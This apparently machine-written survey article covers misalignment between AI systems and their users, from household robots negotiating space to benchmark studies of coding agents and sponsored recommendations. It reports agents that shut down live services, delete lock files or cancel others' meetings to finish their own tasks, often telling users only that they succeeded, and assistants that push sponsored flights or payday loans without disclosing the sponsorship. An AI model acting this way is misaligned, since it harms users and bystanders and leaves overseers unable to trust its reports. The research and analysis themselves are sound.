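# Misalignment between AI systems and their users: conflicting goals, misread instructions and mistaken expectations

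## Three ways an AI system and its user can be misaligned

An AI system and its user are misaligned when a mismatch between them harms what they do together. Their goals may conflict, as when a household robot has to clean the kitchen floor while its owner is standing on it, cooking. The system may misread an instruction. For example, a coding assistant told to "tidy up this file" might delete the programmer's notes. The user may also be mistaken about what the system can do, such as a customer who expects a chatbot to remember last week's conversation when it keeps no record of it.

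In machine learning, "alignment" usually has the wider sense of training models to act as people intend. In *SPEAR*, a position paper in human-computer interaction, Long and Chilton (2026) describe the usual method as a pipeline in which a developer collects human feedback, adjusts a model to fit it and then releases the model as aligned. They object that people rarely have complete or stable intentions for a developer to capture in advance, and that many users learn what they want only when they see what the system produces. A model can therefore suit people in general quite well and still fail to do what a particular person wants on a particular task, which is misalignment with a user in the narrower sense.

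### Interactive roles and the parties to them

An AI system has an interactive role when its job includes dealing with people. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a barista robot, a companion that supports someone at home and a chatbot that handles customers' complaints. The paper uses "AI" broadly, for any robot, program or similar machine that people perceive as acting with some autonomy, so the term also covers a disaster-response drone.

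Much can go wrong with a home companion even when the machine works as built. In *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting*, which Harland and colleagues cite, Tewari and Lindgren (2022) scripted conversations about health between a person, played by an actor, and a small humanoid robot called Nao, controlled by a hidden operator. The scripts included deliberate breakdowns caused by missing or inconsistent knowledge, sudden changes of focus, or conflicting intentions. Twenty people aged 23 to 72 watched the recordings and then gave interviews. The older and middle-aged viewers cared most about empathy and good manners, while the younger ones cared most about response time, gaze and the length of the robot's sentences. So people may hold the same robot to different standards, even when they watch the same conversation.

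Most of these systems involve three parties. The user works with the system. The deployer is the business that offers it to users inside its own product and sets its standing instructions. The developer builds and trains the underlying model. In a café with a robot barista, the customer is the user, the café is the deployer and the robot's maker is the developer, though one company can be both deployer and developer. Researchers on trust in robots make a similar distinction. *When Robots Interact with Groups, Where Does the Trust Reside?* (Wright, Collins and Cameron, 2022), the source of the barista example, cites an earlier model of trust entitled "User, robot, deployer". A customer who is wary of the robot may distrust the machine itself or the café that put it there.

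### The three kinds and where they come from

Harland and colleagues distinguish three kinds of misalignment and attach a consequence to each.

A **goal conflict** exists when the system pursues an outcome, or a way of reaching an outcome, that is incompatible with what the user wants. This includes cases where the system pursues the outcome the user wants, but in a way the user doesn't want. Harland and colleagues name conflict as the consequence.

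An **interpretation gap** is a difference between what the user meant by an instruction and how the system interpreted it. It may lead the system to behave in ways the user neither expected nor wanted.

An **expectation mismatch** is a difference between what the user believes the system can or will do and what it does. It leaves the user frustrated and disappointed or, where the system has human-like features, psychologically uncomfortable.

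The division is convenient but lightly supported. It takes up a few sentences in the introduction to a review of 85 works, published between 2020 and 2023, on apologies by AI systems. The review's own contribution is a framework for describing such apologies. Harland and colleagues, who published the peer-reviewed version in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in December 2025, did not set out to test whether the three kinds are distinct or cover every case. They say only that each consequence "may" follow, and cite one or two earlier works for each.

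Some of those references support their claims better than others. For the link between clashing goals and conflict, Harland and colleagues cite Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, which opens with a robot that asks a cook to step aside so that it can clean. Babel and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 61 and 93 participants, on ways a robot might get a person to give way. They wrote the conflict into the scenario, so their results concern how people respond to the robot's tactics and cannot show that differing goals cause conflict. That probably doesn't need to be shown, because they define a goal conflict as one in which the two parties' goals exclude each other, which makes "incompatible goals result in conflict" nearly true by definition.

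The consequences also differ in type. Conflict is a state between two parties, undesirable behaviour is something the system does, and frustration is something the user feels. But a goal conflict can also frustrate a user, and an interpretation gap can disappoint one. It is therefore safer to classify a case by where the discrepancy lies and use evidence to determine its effects separately.

There is some sign that users recognise these kinds of misalignment. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a workshop study, people kept diaries of their misaligned exchanges with language models. The entries included unmet expectations about a task, though some participants reported no misalignment at all. Other researchers categorise misalignment differently; *LCAM* (2026), for instance, divides it into five layers.

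### How an assistant comes to follow instructions

Many of these systems are assistants built on large language models, and how they receive instructions explains much about how they fail. The developer first trains a model to predict text, which teaches it to use language but doesn't particularly incline it to help anyone. People then write examples of good responses, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Other people compare alternative responses and mark the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer, then adjusts the assistant so that its responses score well on the reward model. Long and Chilton also list constitutional AI, a method in which the developer works from written principles.

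This training happens before anyone uses the model. The people who wrote the examples and made the comparisons knew nothing about the user's employer, budget or schedule, so the model learns a general habit of doing what people in similar situations tend to want.

The deployer then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages. For example, a travel company's system prompt for the booking assistant on its website might give the assistant a name and a tone, limit it to questions about travel, and tell it which airlines to suggest first. The deployer also decides which tools to connect, such as whether the assistant can only look up fares or can also fill in a booking form and charge a card. Users do not normally see the system prompt, and they often cannot see which tools are connected.

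The user's message comes last. Suppose it is "get me to Lisbon for Tuesday's meeting, as cheaply as possible". The model bases its response on both the deployer's text and the user's message, and the developer's training shapes how it responds to them. The user wrote only one sentence of this input and may assume it is all the model received.

### Instruction, intention and interest

People could disagree about what counts as obeying even that one sentence. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) set out six candidates for what an AI system should align with. Three of them matter most between one system and one person.

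The **instruction** is what the user said. A system aligned with instructions does what the user tells it to do, and the problem is that it can take the words too literally. Gabriel illustrates this with King Midas, an example he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did.

The **intention** is what the user meant. The traveller wants to be in the room in Lisbon when the meeting starts, and to spend no more than that requires. A human colleague would understand this easily, but only by drawing on knowledge that the instruction does not contain, such as that meetings start at a fixed hour, that the airport is some distance from the office, and that arriving after everyone has left defeats the purpose of the trip. Gabriel therefore thinks that a system may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including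 the culture and institutions behind it, to close what he calls the "instruction-intention gap".

The **interest** is what would be good for the user. It can differ from the intention because, as Gabriel points out, people form intentions that are irrational, misinformed or harmful. Perhaps the cheapest flight that arrives in time leaves at five in the morning, and the traveller will negotiate badly after three hours' sleep. Perhaps a video call would have been enough. Gabriel describes interest objectively, in terms of goods such as health, security, education, social relationships and autonomy. Including autonomy makes interest harder to serve, because an assistant that overrules the traveller and books a Monday flight so they can sleep protects their health but overrides their autonomy.

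Gabriel's other candidates are revealed preferences (what the user's behaviour shows they prefer), informed preferences (what they would want if they were rational and well informed) and values (what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it). A system can infer revealed preferences from behaviour it observes directly, but many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour. A traveller who has taken the cheapest flight ten times in a row may want to save money, or may have an employer who won't pay for a more expensive one. Informed preferences require someone to correct the observed preferences, and even a rational, well-informed person can want to do harm.

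Gabriel favours principles that rest on values, largely because the other candidates give no guidance on how to weigh one person's claims against another's. He notes that stealing may be in a person's interest, but that this does not entitle them to steal, or a machine to steal for them. He and his colleagues returned to the point in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), asking whether an assistant should consider only its user or other parties too. In commercial products, the deployer is usually one of those other parties.

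Researchers have used this distinction in empirical work, with some limits. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, restated Gabriel's goals in a table. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, drew on that framework to analyse 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands. They kept instructions and intentions as categories but left out interests, preferences and values because they considered chat logs unreliable evidence of these. They also counted a misalignment only where the programmer corrected the agent or pushed back. Their count therefore misses programmers who quietly discard the output and those who are content with a result that is bad for them. Evidence of this kind will always be more informative about instructions and intentions than about interests.

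### The Lisbon request, gone wrong three ways

Each of the three kinds of misalignment can cause the request to the travel assistant to fail. In each case, the meeting starts at 2 p.m. on Tuesday.

In the first version, an airline sponsors the travel company, and the system prompt tells the assistant to favour that airline. Two flights land on Tuesday morning with hours to spare, one at €95 and the sponsor's at €140. The assistant books the sponsor's. It has understood the request correctly, and the user is right to believe that it can buy tickets. But it also has a goal the user doesn't share, favouring the sponsor, and that goal leads it to book the more expensive flight. This is a goal conflict, and the user could not have prevented it with clearer wording, since "as cheaply as possible" was already clear.

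Long and Chilton supply an example of the other variety of goal conflict, in which the quarrel is over the route. A user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent finds a suitable one, discovers that the company's payment account has expired, pays with the user's own saved card instead, and reports only that the flight is booked. The user gets the flight they wanted, along with a charge they never agreed to. (One could also say that the agent misread how far its permission went, so the border with the interpretation gap is not a sharp one.)

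Suppose instead that there is no sponsor, and the cheapest flight on Tuesday costs €60 and lands at four in the afternoon. The assistant takes "Tuesday" as the date of travel and the price as the thing to minimise, and books it. This is an interpretation gap, because the assistant acted on a reading the user did not mean, without any competing aim of its own. The user contributed to the gap by leaving out the hour of the meeting. This is underspecification, in which a request leaves open a choice that its success depends on. The assistant could have avoided the mistake by asking one question before the purchase. Long and Chilton imagine an agent that responds to a request for an "affordable and convenient" flight by proposing a route, a price limit and a range of hours, so that the user can correct its assumptions before it spends any money.

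In the last version, the assistant finds the €95 flight, which is the right one, and replies that this is the best option and that it hopes the trip goes well. It cannot buy a ticket, because the travel company has connected it only to a fare search. The user takes the reply for a confirmation and closes the window. This is an expectation mismatch, because the assistant understood the request and had no competing aim, but the user has a false belief about what it did. That does not make it the user's fault, since the reply sounded like the end of a transaction and a company that advertises "your personal travel agent" invites people to think it sells tickets. Unless something prompts the user to look for a booking reference, they will discover the mistake at the airport on Tuesday morning, when the €95 fare may well be gone.

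## Conflicting goals when the system has its own task

Babel and colleagues use a strict definition of a goal conflict, in which the two goals exclude each other. A household robot that has to clean the kitchen while its owner is cooking there seems to meet this definition, but this depends on how narrowly the goals are stated. If the robot has to clean the floor at six o'clock, the owner cannot cook then, but if it can clean at any time this evening, both tasks can be done.

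A conflict may be over ends or only over means, including timing and who pays. The flight charged to the user's own card was a conflict over means. An owner who is cooking for guests probably wants a clean floor before they arrive, so the conflict in the kitchen is about timing. A traveller in a railway station has no particular stake in the station's floor and just needs the space that the cleaning machine needs. The robot can offer the cook something the cook already wants, but it is harder to do that for the traveller.

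### Degrees of conflict

Suppose each possible outcome in the kitchen has a value from 0 to 10 for the robot's task and another for the cook.

| Outcome | Robot's task | Cook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Clean in 20 minutes | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Do not clean | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The best outcome for the robot's task is the worst one for the cook, but their goals conflict only partially. Waiting scores 2 points lower for the task than cleaning now, but 10 points higher for the cook. It also scores 8 points higher for the task than not cleaning at all, and no lower for the cook.

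Adding the columns assumes that a point is worth the same in each, which is doubtful when one column is for a robot vacuum and the other is for a person. But the result doesn't depend much on this assumption. Cleaning now comes out ahead only if a point for the robot's task is worth more than five times as much as a point for the cook.

Many everyday conflicts are partial in this way, because the system can usually do its task later or in another room. Conflicts are harder to resolve without such alternatives. If the guests arrive in 15 minutes, a floor that is clean in 20 minutes may be worth nothing to the task, in which case all three outcomes total 10.

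Suppose a small lift has room for either a delivery robot or a person with heavy shopping, but not both. Going first is worth 10 to either of them, and taking the next ride is worth 6. Either order totals 16, so choosing between them requires a rule about priority or more information about the two parties. If the person can't stand for long and waiting is worth only 1 to them, sending the robot first totals 11, while sending the person first still totals 16, so the person should go first.

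### Conflict within a group

People other than the user may have a stake in what an AI system does. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) adapts a model of public controversy to score misalignment in such cases. The score always refers to a particular population of agents, human or artificial, and to a particular problem area, such as buying groceries. On this view, a claim that a system is misaligned must specify with whom and about what.

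Each agent holds at most one goal in each area. Every pair of goals has a degree of conflict, c, which runs from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive) and stands for the probability that the two goals are incompatible. In the simplest version, misalignment is the chance that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals, which is the average of c over all pairs. The fuller version gives each agent a weight, w, between 0 and 1, for how important the area is to that agent:

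misalignment in an area = the average, over all pairs of agents, of c × √(w₁ × w₂)

The overall score is the average across areas.

The choice of population can change the score a great deal, and a low score for a group can hide a severe conflict between the system and one user. With only the cook and the robot, fully opposed and with full weights, misalignment is 1. If three housemates who want the floor cleaned immediately join them, only the four pairs that include the cook are in conflict, out of ten. The score falls to 0.4, although the cook is no better off.

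Kierans and colleagues work through an example with a customer, a retailer and a recommender system set to maximise the value of each order. For food, where the customer wants convenience at a low price, they set every conflict at 0.1 and obtain a misalignment of 0.09. For household goods, where the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, they set the conflict with the recommender's goal at 0.9, and misalignment rises to 0.42. The overall score is 0.26. The researchers estimated these inputs themselves, so the example shows how the formula behaves but doesn't measure misalignment in any actual shop.

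The model also leaves out features that matter in the kitchen. It treats conflict as symmetric, but the cook loses 10 points if the robot cleans now, while the robot's task loses only 2 if the robot waits. The model describes goals at a single moment and omits both the ways one goal might help another and power between agents.

### How a robot can get someone to move

Power matters a good deal when a robot must ask a person to give way. In two online experiments, Babel and colleagues compared fifteen ways of handling this conflict in each of two settings.

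The public setting was a corridor in a railway station. The 61 participants, mostly students, imagined loading luggage into lockers and blocking a cleaner's path. They watched short videos of an industrial cleaning robot, a small Roomba vacuum cleaner, a humanoid robot called Pepper, and a human cleaner pushing the industrial machine. They then read descriptions of what the cleaner did or said and chose a response. Each participant judged only five of the fifteen approaches, so about twenty people judged each one.

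The private setting was the participant's own kitchen, 15 minutes before a party. The 93 participants, who were of more varied ages, considered Roomba, Pepper and a second humanoid robot, TIAGo. They also imagined the same behaviour from a household member and from a domestic helper.

Thirteen approaches appeared in both settings, with the wording adapted:

- Three that the researchers expected to seem neutral: waiting, explaining the task, and pointing out how the person would benefit.
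- Five that they expected people to like: a polite appeal, thanks, an apology, a joke and a plea for sympathy.
- Five that they expected people to dislike: repeating a demand three times, giving a command, making a threat, approaching abruptly, and coming into contact with the luggage or within five centimetres of the person's feet.

At the station, the robot could also draw bystanders' attention by promising public thanks or by getting louder. At home, it could make a small request before a larger one (the foot-in-the-door technique) or offer humbler thanks.

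The disliked approaches worked worse in both settings, although Babel and colleagues had predicted they would work better. At the station, 86% of participants said they would move for a robot that promised public thanks, compared with 41% for one that got louder. At home, people were less willing to move. The foot-in-the-door request persuaded 46%, and "Thank you for leaving the kitchen", said before the person had agreed to leave, persuaded 26%.

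These percentages count only people who said they would move before finishing their own task. At home, participants tended to prefer finishing before they moved, which is the 20-minute option in the table above. A designer who relied only on this measure could count the best outcome for both sides as a failure.

Waiting was as acceptable to people as any other approach, and explanations, benefits and polite requests did about as well. In both settings, people accepted a robot's behaviour more when it seemed more polite and trustworthy. A human-like body did not generally make a robot more acceptable. At the station, people accepted an abrupt approach more readily from the small Roomba than from the other cleaners, and at home they accepted jokes and pleas for sympathy only from a member of the household.

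Commands and threats did badly on both counts. The station robot threatened to call security, and the kitchen robot threatened to go on strike. At the station, the command did no better than silent waiting. At home, the threat did no better than waiting, and perhaps the command didn't either, but the paper's results and summary are inconsistent on this. Depending on the setting and which of the disliked approaches the robot used, between a tenth and a third of participants said they would deliberately disobey it. Psychologists call this reactance, which means resisting a demand because it threatens one's freedom to choose. Nine people in the kitchen study wrote that they would switch the robot off.

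Babel and colleagues favour the explanation that people regard a domestic robot as a servant and object when it gives orders. Their data fit this. At the station, people were more likely to comply with a pushy robot if they thought it held the power in the situation. At home, people who thought the robot had more power were less likely to comply, even when it was polite. But the settings also differed in their robots, wording and participants, so the comparison can't show that status made the difference. The content of the threats may matter too, because a threat to stop working is unlikely to sway a cook who wants the robot out of the kitchen.

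People are likely to have repeated conflicts with a household robot, and a tactic that works once may annoy them when repeated. In *It Will Not Take Long!*, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2022) had 103 people deal online with the same domestic robot six times over two sessions. The robot appealed, commanded or played down its request, and either did or didn't thank people who gave way. Playing down the request and then thanking people worked best, and people found the robot more trustworthy over time. People said they would give way to the robot about as often as to a member of their household only when it used this combination. Playing down the request probably works by making the interruption seem minor. If so, it is honest only when the job really is short.

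### Who takes the lift

*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) varied what people expected of a robot before they met it. The 335 participants watched first-person videos of a humanoid delivery robot at a lift too small for both of them, and imagined being in a hurry with heavy shopping. Some had read that the robot would give priority to humans, and others that it would not always do so and behaved "in a dominant manner". The robot then said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and added that the food was getting cold. Participants chose whether to give way before they saw whether the robot entered or waited. Those who gave way then watched the lift leave without them for 30 seconds.

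In an earlier trial without any request, between 34% and 48% of each group had said they would let the robot go first. The highest figure after a request was 83%, among people who expected an assertive robot and heard the polite appeal. This did not differ significantly from the 68% in one of the groups that expected a submissive robot and heard the same appeal, or from the 65% among people who expected an assertive robot and heard the command. The 83% may also reflect people's doubt that they had a choice, because they had just learned that the robot tends to push ahead.

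Participants found the command less acceptable than the appeal, but they weren't significantly less willing to give way. This seems at odds with the 2021 results, possibly because the lift robot justified its command, while the earlier robots just told people to step aside or leave the kitchen. People still thought less of a polite robot if it entered first after they had been led to expect it to wait. In several groups, people said they would give way more often to a human courier than to a robot that behaved the same way.

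All of these studies measured what people said they would do. A video conveys little of a robot's weight or speed, and it is easier to be generous to a robot when you aren't really cooking dinner. Babel and colleagues reply that earlier work found similar attitudes in imagined and real encounters, and that an approach people reject on video is unlikely to please them in person. This is a good reason to rule out threats, but a weaker reason to expect 83% of people to stand aside at a real lift.

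### Agents that do not have to ask

A cleaning robot needs the cook's cooperation because it can't lift the cook out of the way, but a software agent with wide permissions can often remove whatever is blocking its task.

In *CLASHBENCH*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with that ability. They built 268 cases in which an agent receives a task that needs a resource existing work is already using, such as a graphics processor, a locked file or a meeting room. They first checked that the new task succeeded when the resource was free, ran into trouble while the existing work held it, and succeeded again once it was released. They then ran 17 models through three coding-agent programs: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode.

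In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing work failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Claude Code. One agent, asked to start a training job, shut down a live service that was using the graphics processor and reported only that training was running. Another needed a room for a client meeting, cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get it, and reported the booking as a simple success.

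These are conflicts over means. The user wants the training job to run, but presumably not by disrupting a service that someone depends on. Here too, agents displaced the existing work more often when the conflict was greater. They did so in 54.5% of runs where a lock or reservation gave the resource to one holder, compared with 13.9% where both tasks could run together at reduced speed.

Ignorance of the conflict explains only part of this. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and they deliberately interfered with the existing work in 68.5% of those. Some described what they were doing as routine. One agent found a lock file that another process was using, said it would clear the file and try again, and then deleted it.

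In 65.6% of the runs where an agent reported the conflict, it interfered before the user could decide what to do. In 19.4%, it stopped and left the decision to the user. Xie and colleagues separately audited the final answers from successful, deliberate takeovers. In 31.9% of them, the agent claimed success and mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. They call this "deceptive concealment", which goes a little further than their evidence, since an agent may leave out a step without intending to hide it, although the user is equally uninformed in both cases.

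Asking the agent to avoid affecting existing work cut the takeover rate by only about 6 percentage points, to 38.2% of runs. Explicit permission to stop other processes raised the rate by about the same amount. Xie and colleagues conclude that shared machines need technical barriers, such as narrower privileges and tools that show who owns a process.

The 44.5% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use, because every case contained a conflict by design and the agents could run commands without a person approving each one. Xie and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test. They also relied on a language model to judge whether interference was deliberate and whether the agent disclosed it, although its verdicts held up well when they checked samples of 50 by hand.

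### When a system should hold its ground

In most of these examples the system should have waited or asked, but its task may protect someone who isn't present. A hospital robot carrying urgent medicine may meet a visitor at the lift, and if it lets the visitor go first, the patient upstairs waits longer for the medicine. Babel and colleagues give similar examples in their 2021 paper, including a security robot that directs an evacuation and a household robot that calls an ambulance. In the lift study they ask whether robots should sometimes have a right to priority because they act as proxies for people.

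The same study gives reasons for a robot to yield. A delivery robot may not recognise that the person beside it cannot stand for long or has no other way upstairs. Babel and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps always be free to refuse a robot's request without fear of consequences such as shame. A company could also describe almost any errand as urgent, since every delivery has a customer waiting.

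The disagreement is largely about how well a system can judge the stakes and whether a person can settle the matter in time. A system has good reason to insist on using the lift when it is delivering medicine that a patient needs within minutes, but little reason when it is delivering noodles that are getting cold.

It also matters whether the system is refusing to do something or taking something for itself. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to free disk space by deleting a colleague's dataset. One answer is that the agent should obey, because the colleague may have agreed and the agent can't check. An assistant that second-guesses its user whenever someone else might object would soon be useless. The other answer is that the agent should decline until it knows the colleague has agreed. Refusing barely inconveniences the user, who can delete the files themselves, while a wrongful deletion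 may destroy months of the colleague's work. The second answer is stronger when the harm is serious and hard to reverse, but it doesn't justify the agent deleting other people's files for its own task.

For such conflicts, Xie and colleagues recommend that the agent first look for a way to do its task without disturbing existing work. If it can't find one, it should explain the conflict and let the user decide. This works well when everything at stake belongs to the user, but the user's consent isn't enough to disturb a colleague's work. An agent with permission to stop a process on a shared machine can't tell from that permission whose process it is.

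A system that refuses should probably do so plainly. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) studied how politely robots should word a refusal and found that people considered direct, formal language more effective and appropriate than indirect, informal language. The agent with the full disk would do better to say that it will not delete the dataset without the colleague's agreement than to hint that there might be a nicer way to free up space.

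## Conflicting goals when the system serves someone else or seeks approval

Some of these conflicts are harder for users to notice than others. A cook can see that the cleaning robot needs the kitchen floor, but a traveller whose booking assistant favours a sponsor sees only a recommended flight and may never learn of the conflict. People who share an assistant may not know what the others have asked it to do. Approval-seeking is even harder to notice, because agreement and praise feel like good service.

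### How the deployer's instructions rank against the user's

Developers train many language models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages, and those outrank text from tools, such as a web page the model has opened. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content and a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi. A model that follows the hierarchy will refuse the user's request.

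Deployers need some ranking like this. A bank can't use an assistant that any customer can talk into revealing someone else's balance. But the hierarchy gives the same priority to an instruction that protects customers and one that favours a sponsor, and users can rarely tell which is which. According to Neumann and colleagues, most providers keep their system prompts confidential and also tell their models not to reveal them. The 109 people they surveyed overwhelmingly wanted more transparency. Without it, a user may think a recommendation reflects the model's judgement when it came from the deployer.

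Models don't follow the hierarchy reliably, however. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built 1,080 scenarios containing instructions that no single reply could satisfy. In one, the instructions come from the deployer, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note, and each requires a different style of capitalisation. The researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only where each instruction appeared and who seemed to have sent it. They tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI gpt-oss families.

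When later instructions conflicted with a policy the deployer had set at the start of the conversation, every Qwen model followed the policy less than half the time. With extended reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B followed it in 6% of conflicts and Qwen3.5-27B in 42%. The gpt-oss models followed the deployer in most of the conflicts where they acted at all.

The placement of conflicting instructions strongly affected which one the models followed. When both were in the same message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, that fell to between 23% and 63%. In tasks that involved tools and files, the models followed a policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was in the system message than when the same text was in a user message and labeled as coming from the deployer.

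This unreliability doesn't necessarily help users. The later instruction that overrides the deployer's might come from a web page rather than the user, and the policy it overrides might be one that protects the user's data. These conflicts were mostly about matters such as formatting and file locations, and none of the models was a closed commercial one, so the percentages may not apply to the best-known assistants. Perhaps more importantly, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, according to a keyword search, so the user would usually not learn that the model had chosen between them.

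### Sponsored flights

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does when following the deployer's instruction would cost the user money. The model acted as a travel-booking assistant much like the one in the Lisbon example. The system prompt suggested giving priority to certain airlines, chosen at random for each trial, that paid the booking company a commission. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

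Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Newer models may behave differently.

The models also treated users differently according to their apparent wealth. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. To separate the influences on this choice, Wu and colleagues gave the models explicit figures for the user's wealth and the commission, and fitted this equation to their recommendations:

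log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

Here α is the model's general inclination to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the user's extra cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. Suppose the fares are $600 and $1,400. For a user with $2,000, the fraction is −0.4, so a model with a high β will be much less likely to recommend the sponsored flight. For a user with $200,000, it is −0.004, which makes almost no difference.

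Most models had a moderate or high α and gave some weight to the user's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission. So they were not simply maximising the company's income. Being told that an airline was a sponsor seems to have been enough for them to favour it, though Wu and colleagues note that models that already favoured the sponsor heavily had little room to respond to a higher commission.

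In another test, the user asked the assistant to book a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative anyway in 88% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 98%, though it almost never described the sponsored flight as the better one. Users who don't know about the sponsorship have no reason to discount the suggestion. Wu and colleagues warn that such omissions could break US rules on deceptive advertising.

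*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the experiment merely shows models following instructions, which is usually considered good. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a wealthier traveller might reasonably pay more for a better airline.

The blog is right that the study didn't test any travel company's actual assistant. Its point about airlines is weaker, because the researchers chose the sponsors at random, so an airline's quality can't explain why models favoured whichever one was paying. Obedience doesn't fully explain the results either. When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

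### A request that removes most of the effect

Users may be able to counter this bias by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. When the user asked for the table first, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero.

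The table probably works because the flights differed mainly in price, and a table puts the prices side by side. But users have to think to ask for one, and those who don't suspect sponsorship have little reason to.

The same team found a problem that they don't expect comparison or better-informed users to solve. A user described being in financial distress, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted such a loan in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 out of 1,000. The researchers counted replies that contained certain names or phrases, which could include warnings against the loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested that few were warnings. A table comparing three payday lenders would not help this user much, since the user may be better off avoiding all three. Maier,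 Sopa and colleagues conclude that only the model's own safety training can prevent it from promoting these loans.

Exact rates in such studies deserve some caution. The replication team found three faults in their first attempt, each of which shifted a result by tens of percentage points. One made it look as if models nearly always disclosed the sponsorship. GPT-4o also recommended the sponsored flight in only 45% of their trials, compared with the 71% they calculated from the original study, possibly because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

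### Other routes for a sponsor's influence

An assistant can favour a sponsor through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Suppose one pair of headphones has better sound, the sponsor's pair is more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. If the assistant asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life, many people will truthfully answer "comfort", including some who care most about sound. An honest recommendation based on that answer will favour the sponsor's pair.

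*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested selective questioning on simulated shoppers. Instructing a model to ask about the sponsor's strength but not its rival's raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. Only telling the model that the platform would benefit from one product changed nothing. The experiment had 40 test cases, all built on one simple template, so it shows that the technique can work but not that any shop uses it.

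An assistant's recommendations may also depend on whom it is assigned to serve. Li describes Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) as varying the party for whom a shopping agent acts, and the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "role-induced sponsorship bias". If a role alone can produce such a bias, a deployer could tilt recommendations without naming a sponsor.

### Whether people follow sponsored advice

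Nobody bought a ticket in the flight studies, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect on people's choices. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers browsed a catalogue of real Kindle books and picked one to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

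Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. The others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For one group, the assistant showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. For the other three groups, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups also received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and in another the assistant was told to hide what it was doing.

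| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
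| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference by itself, but active persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The warning and labels reduced that share by 5.7 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Hidden persuasion was less effective, presumably because a model that must stay unnoticed can't push as hard, but it still worked much better than placement alone.

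Detection accuracy is the proportion of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people scored zero. Only 22.3% of the ordinary persuasion group reported any bias, but they were usually right about which books the assistant had favoured, so the main difficulty was noticing the bias at all.

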